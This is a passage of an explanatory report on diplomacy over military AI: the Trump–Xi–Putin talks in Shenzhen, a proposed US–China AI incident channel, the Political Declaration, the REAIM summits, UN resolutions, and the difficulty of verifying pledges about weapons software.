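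The arrangement's one real advantage is that the trade officials keep meeting, because both governments want something from those talks. China, by contrast, could walk away from the nuclear talks in 2024 without losing much. But a quarrel over tariffs or chips could now interrupt the AI talks too. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

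Choosing economic officials may also steer the agenda away from weapons. Hass thought in July that the most pressing topic was AI's power to amplify cyber threats to critical infrastructure, and Edelman added the risk that terrorists might use AI to make biological weapons. Washington and Beijing can discuss criminals and terrorists without revealing anything about their own forces. An agreement on those dangers would be useful, but it would not make the encounter at the reef safer.

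It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but neither the Chinese readout nor Bessent's reported remarks about the meeting mention a session of the dialogue.

### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi both wanted humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and counted this among the main achievements of the trip (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). If he was right, this understanding is much broader than the one reached in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons.

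But his account contains two different rules. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that the technology "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and later spoke only of launching a major military operation. The first rule would apply to a patrol boat whose software decides to shoot. The second probably would not, since one drone boat firing at another is hardly a major operation, even though such an exchange could start an unintended war. "Involved" is also vague, because it could describe an officer who only sent the boat out hours before it fired.

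The Chinese account does not confirm either rule. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", a general principle he had already stated in September. The readout mentions no agreement on military AI and presents Xi's statement as his own view, not a joint position. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported contrasting positions at the talks, with Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation.

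Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The Lima statement appeared in an official White House readout, with wording that others could hold both presidents to. The Shenzhen understanding instead rests on what one participant, Bessent, told a television interviewer, though he may well have reported the conversation accurately.

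### Russia, and the three-way summit

The Russian part of the commission's plan failed early. US and Russian officials met for the Strategic Security Dialogue in 2021, but the United States halted it after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. New START, the treaty that limited the two countries' long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. In April a US official said that the United States had given Russia and China detailed proposals on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing. Diplomats told *Arms Control Today* that they could not confirm that it had delivered any written proposal.

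On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen for more than an hour, the first three-way talks between leaders of their countries (Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026)). They issued a four-point declaration on reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war (full text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026)). They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, but the declaration does not mention AI.

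Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, traced the declaration's sentence about nuclear war to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985 and suggested that the whole text belonged in the trash. Trump, Xi and Putin set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, and Putin said that the statement would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

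Still, China, which broke off its nuclear risk talks with the United States in 2024, has now promised in writing to hold such talks with both the United States and Russia. If those talks begin, AI would be a suitable topic. Sun had already suggested asking Russia, Britain and France to adopt the principle of human control over the use of nuclear weapons. China and the United States accepted that principle in 2024, so extending it to Russia would have needed only one more sentence in the declaration.

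### Would anyone use the incident channel?

The incident channel is the most practical result of these talks. Lonergan argues that it should count as a confidence-building measure rather than arms control, because it restrains neither country's AI and has no enforcement or verification. She looks to US–Soviet experience for guidance but cautions that today's rivalry and technology are different. As a confidence-building measure, the channel succeeds if it makes misreadings less likely, however the competition develops.

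Lawfare suggested two Cold War agreements as models. The Hotline Agreement of 1963 created a direct line, and the Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971 set out when to use one. Under the 1971 agreement, each superpower had to notify the other immediately if an accidental or unauthorised incident might detonate a nuclear weapon, or if its warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference. The 2026 channel resembles the 1963 hotline but so far has no equivalent of the 1971 rules. Berkowitz noted in September that it is not clear which incidents would justify a message or what each side would tell the other.

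One proposal, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, would fill this gap with a short list: malfunctions, loss of control, theft, misuse by non-state groups, and unintended effects across borders. It would leave clearly hostile acts by a state to other channels. The list suits a runaway program that spreads from one country's networks into the other's. It works less well at the reef, where nobody knows in the first hour whether the shooting was a malfunction or an attack. The government whose boat fired could still use the channel to say what it knew, but the government whose boat was hit would have to guess which channel to use.

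A hotline would help only if someone answered it, and Chinese officials refused to take American calls when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, whom Baptista and Chen quote, explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until the top leadership has settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer". The experts who proposed the hotline were worried about decisions that might have to be made in minutes. A China-US Focus commentary on the Geneva talks also questioned the value of an AI hotline, given the record of earlier crisis channels, and predicted that the most productive talks on military AI would stay outside government.

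Even a prompt answer may not convince the other side. Suppose the Chinese boat fired and Washington thinks there is a 30% chance that Beijing ordered it. Beijing sends a message calling it an accident. If Beijing would send that message after 90% of real accidents and 80% of deliberate attacks, Washington's estimate should fall only to 28%. Now suppose Beijing must also make a concession, such as withdrawing every Chinese drone boat in the area, and would do so after 90% of accidents but only 20% of deliberate attacks. Washington's estimate should then fall to 9%.

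These figures are invented, but they also show how a channel that works well can be dangerous. In the second case, if no message arrives, Washington's estimate should rise to 77%, because an innocent government would nearly always have called. If Chinese officials were silent only because they were waiting for instructions, Washington could mistake the delay for a sign of guilt.

Defenders of the channel would address part of this problem by using it even when nothing is wrong. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing dialogue modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the US and Chinese armed forces discuss safety at sea. They argue that such arrangements last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit in practical ways. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first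 AI crisis*, also want the two governments to talk regularly. Routine contact would show each side how quickly the other normally replies, making silence easier to interpret.

Exchanging routine notices every month would not be enough to answer Freeman's objection, because officials may still go quiet in a crisis. To answer it, Beijing would have to let a duty officer send a first message without asking the leadership. Jiang's proposal suggests a message that might be harmless enough to delegate, saying that the operation was unusual and is still under investigation. This would not admit or promise anything, but it could give the other government a reason to wait.

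## What have states pledged about military AI, and can the pledges be checked?

The United States made its broadest pledge on military AI without China or Russia. In February 2023, at a summit in The Hague, the State Department published a draft *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. In November it released a revised text for other countries to endorse. China and Russia were missing from the first list of endorsers, according to DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI*. Later that month, 45 countries had joined but China still had not, Wang reported in the South China Morning Post. People who list China as an endorser may be confusing the Political Declaration with a looser "call to action" from the Hague summit, which China endorsed according to the Dutch government.

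### The Political Declaration

The Political Declaration is not a treaty. In their commentary on it, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023) point out that the declaration neither changes nor adds to any state's legal obligations. Shawn Steene helped develop the declaration at the Pentagon.

The declaration's ten measures concern how a state manages its own military AI, from payroll and promotion software to weapons. Endorsing states should review whether their systems are lawful, have senior officials oversee the high-consequence ones, define what each system is for and test it throughout its life. They should also train users to understand a system's limits and resist automation bias, and have safeguards against failure, such as a way to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

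A navy that followed the ten measures would be less likely to send out a patrol boat that malfunctions. But the commission also worried that rival systems would interact in ways nobody had tested, and none of the measures addresses that risk.

Endorsing states also promise to publicise their commitment, to release "appropriate information" about what they have done, and to keep meeting. When the draft came out, no other country had publicly joined the United States. The number of endorsing states was 47 in mid-November 2023 (Vergun, *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*). By March 2024 it was 54, and the State Department hosted a first plenary where endorsers planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States (Akin Gump, *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI*, 2024). It is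 unclear whether the Trump administration, which has opposed milder texts at the United Nations, still convenes the group.

### What the negotiators took out

Wider support required concessions. The November text differs in several places from the February draft, which Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* set out point by point.

| Subject | February 2023 draft | November 2023 text |
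|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Humans stay in control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on use | No mention |
| Human judgment | Personnel use "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Personnel use "appropriate care" |
| Principles for military AI | Adopt, publish and implement | Adopt and implement |
| Switching off a faulty system | Engineers should build in the ability | One example of a possible safeguard |
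| Exports | A subject for further talks | No mention |
| Automation bias | No mention | Training should reduce it |

The most important cut was the sentence on nuclear weapons. Depp (2024) explains in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* that many of the countries Washington wanted to attract have no nuclear weapons and feared that agreeing to constrain them would legitimise them. The sentence would have gone further than the commission's rule, which reserved only the launch decision for humans. It also covered "informing" a decision, which arguably includes the early-warning software that alerts a president that an attack has begun.

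Depp considered the other changes improvements or very minor. The new line on automation bias is an improvement. But the text no longer explicitly calls for human judgment, because it lost the words "appropriate levels of human judgment", which came from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon policy that the commission had relied on. Dropping "publish" also gave outsiders less to check.

### What the United States promised alone

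American policy stayed the same after the nuclear sentence was dropped. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for the same actions, and Britain and France had joined it in a similar statement. Congress then wrote into the defence authorisation act for 2025 the narrower policy that AI should not compromise the need for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The statute is harder to reverse than a review that each administration rewrites, but it protects human control over carrying out the decision more clearly than human control over the information behind it.

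The main American rule on conventional weapons is still the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09. The department reissued it in January 2023 and kept the two senior reviews and a list of exceptions to them. One exception covers weapons that defend an uncrewed vessel against other equipment while an operator supervises. The American boat at the reef could therefore carry such a weapon without a senior review, unless the navy meant it to fire after the radio link had dropped. The Pentagon can rewrite the directive without asking Congress.

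### Three summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The first, in The Hague, produced the call to action. The second, in Seoul in September 2024, adopted a non-binding "Blueprint for Action" under which humans would make the key decisions on using nuclear weapons. Nearly 100 countries took part, but China did not sign (Fortune, *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons*, 2024). Russia was not invited because of its invasion of Ukraine, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*. Two months later, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed almost the same nuclear principle in Lima, so China probably had a different reason for not signing in Seoul.

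At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the joint declaration, and the United States and China did not (Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026)). The declaration had 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, rigorous testing, and sharing information about national oversight "where consistent with national security". Yasmin Afina, a researcher who advised on the process, said that some governments were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies. Delegates also blamed strained relations between the United States and Europe for the small number of signatories.

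Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" between setting responsible limits and fearing that those limits would hold them back against adversaries. The commission used the same term in 2021. If the description is right, another voluntary pledge will not change what a determined government chooses to do.

### The votes at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted three resolutions on military AI, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

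| Resolution | For | Against | Abstained | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in the military domain | 167 | 5 | 5 | Against | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Against | Abstained |
| AI in nuclear command and control | 118 | 9 | 44 | Against | Against | Abstained |

The first resolution placed few demands on states, and its main practical effect was to arrange three days of informal discussion in Geneva. The United States had voted for a similar text in 2024 and explained its reversal by warning of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology" (Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). It also reversed its 2024 support for a resolution on autonomous weapons. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial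 intelligence and international peace and security*, attribute that second reversal partly to the change of administration.

Britain and France voted against the nuclear resolution although both had promised, with the United States, to keep humans in control, so a vote against it does not show that a government plans to automate its launch decisions. The resolution demanded human control and oversight of entire command, control and communications systems until all nuclear weapons are gone. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) report in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear-armed state opposed it or abstained, which did not surprise them. In 2023, states without nuclear weapons had objected to a sentence on controlling those weapons, and in 2025 the nuclear-armed states would not support the General Assembly's wording on the subject. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*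 (2026) describes the resolution as a cautious step towards reducing risk, limited by that divide and by rivalry.

The United States did not attend the Geneva discussion in June 2026, and Russia's representative firmly opposed any binding measures, according to Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. The other participants considered options ranging from a ban on AI in targeting to simple exchanges of information, but agreed on little beyond the need for further talks.

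### A definition, and two more years of talks

The commission rejected a ban in 2021 partly because states could not agree on what an autonomous weapon was. In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, a first step towards talks on a possible treaty (Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026)).

States had spent much of the previous year arguing over whether to keep the word "lethal" in the definition. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping it. Bruun and colleagues report that most other states wanted to remove it, partly because it might exempt weapons that only injure people or damage objects. That exemption would cover two uncrewed boats that shoot at each other. The International Committee of the Red Cross suggested a compromise, under which a weapon would not be excluded from the definition merely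 because some uses of it kill nobody. Israel and the United States gave the idea initial support.

States also moved towards requiring "context-appropriate human control and judgment". The phrase lets the amount of control vary with the setting, as the commission had wanted. The United States agreed that such control helps armed forces obey the law but denied that the law already requires it.

In November the states reviewing the weapons convention extended the talks for two years, aiming to develop rules by 2028. Russian opposition had softened the text (Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)). Many countries want a treaty, but these talks work by consensus, so Russia can block one. The General Assembly can act by majority, but a treaty it produced would not bind a state that refused to join.

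### Why China and Russia resist

Russia has been the more consistent of the two. It has argued in papers for the Geneva weapons talks that existing humanitarian law is enough and that each state should decide for itself how humans control its weapons.

China endorses limits more readily in principle. In a December 2021 position paper, it urged major powers to avoid strategic miscalculation, keep weapons under human control and not seek absolute military advantage through AI. Its delegation repeated much of this in A Coruña and also promised to avoid an AI arms race and "maintain policy transparency", according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. But China defines the autonomous weapons it considers unacceptable narrowly. In a 2022 paper for the weapons talks, it described them as ones that, among other things, nobody can stop after activation,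 which would exclude a patrol boat that its navy can recall.

The Chinese government did not give a detailed public reason for refusing to sign in A Coruña. Jin Liang, a reporter for the official newspaper Beijing Daily, offered several. He thought the principles were vague and could lock in a Western lead while China was still catching up. He described American motives with more hostility than Chinese ones, but argued that both countries worried about rivals who might sign and then cheat, because military secrecy makes such rules extremely hard to verify.

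### Why software is hard to inspect

Pledges about military AI are harder to check than limits on missile silos, which an inspector can count. A patrol boat looks the same whether or not its software waits for an operator's permission to fire, and its navy could change that setting with an update the day after an inspection. CNAS warned in 2021 that governments could find it harder to judge one another's capabilities as military strength moves into software.

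Inspectors could take a digital fingerprint of the code, a short number that changes if anyone alters the program, and compare it on their next visit. But navies often update software for good reasons, so a changed fingerprint would not prove a violation. A matching one would show only that the code was the same, not how the boat would behave in an unfamiliar situation. To learn that, inspectors would have to study the code or test it at length, which would reveal how the boat recognises a threat. They could then tell their own navy how to deceive it.

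The commission's idea of spot-checking weapons' operating logs avoids some of these problems. If 10% of a navy's engagements broke an agreed rule, inspectors who checked 22 logs would have a 90% chance of finding at least one violation. If only 1% did, they would need to check 230 for the same chance. These figures assume that the logs are complete and accurate. A more serious problem is that old logs would not reveal a plan to load different software on the first day of a war, even if the navy had obeyed the rule in every exercise for ten years.

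The Political Declaration calls for AI systems that a state's "relevant defense personnel" can audit, but Steene and Jenks explain that this gives no access to anyone outside that state's defence establishment. In October 2025 the United States told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that AI would increase confidence in arms control agreements (United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025)). Software that finds missile launchers in satellite images could increase confidence in a missile treaty, but it would not reveal the setting inside the boat.

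More has happened on standards. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research and the UN human rights office launched voluntary guidelines at A Coruña for companies that make military AI. The institute also published data on how states rank the need for assurance, or evidence that a system works safely, when buying different kinds of AI (UNIDIR (2026)). Governments could compare one another's purchasing rules and testing standards without seeing any code.

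A rival can compare a state's published doctrine with how its forces behave in exercises. If Chinese observers watched an uncrewed American boat lose its radio link and turn for home, they would learn how one version of the software responded on one day. Several exercises with the same result would suggest a policy. If the doctrine said that boats return home when they lose contact, a boat that stayed and opened fire would show that the claim was false. Repeated observations can indicate how a navy normally operates, but they cannot rule out a hidden wartime mode.

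### Is a pledge worth having if nobody can check it?

The commission thought Russian and Chinese commitments to a ban would be empty. The Arms Control Association called the American draft a positive signal but an inadequate response to the dangers (Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023)). Depp said that a text does little to change behaviour if only countries that already agree with it endorse it.

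Lauren Kahn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the Political Declaration "incredibly significant" and a practical path towards binding rules (CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails*). The declaration could affect procurement, because an official who wants a longer test can cite her own government's commitment, and a supplier that hopes to sell to several endorsing states has a reason to meet the same standard in all of them. It could also matter to allies, who need to know whether they can operate safely alongside one another's autonomous systems. Depp warned that countries might refuse to combine their forces with systems they considered unsafe. These effects are plausible, but neither Kahn nor Depp identifies a weapon that a government redesigned or delayed because of the declaration.

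The pledges do less to shape a rival's expectations. The United States supported the UN texts of 2024 and opposed their successors a year later, though no change in the technology explains the reversal. Chinese planners therefore have little reason to assume that a voluntary American pledge will outlast the administration that made it.

How much verification matters depends on what a state gives up by keeping its promise. A navy that tests its autonomous boats, trains its officers to doubt them and can switch them off has fewer accidents even if its rival does none of this. It has little reason to cheat, so nobody needs to inspect it. It has more reason to break a rule that a boat must wait for human permission before firing, because the side that breaks the rule may shoot first in a battle. Most of the Political Declaration consists of promises like testing and training. Limits on how fast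 or how independently a weapon may fire are more like the permission rule, and a government would want proof that its rivals were keeping them. Nobody yet knows how to provide that proof.
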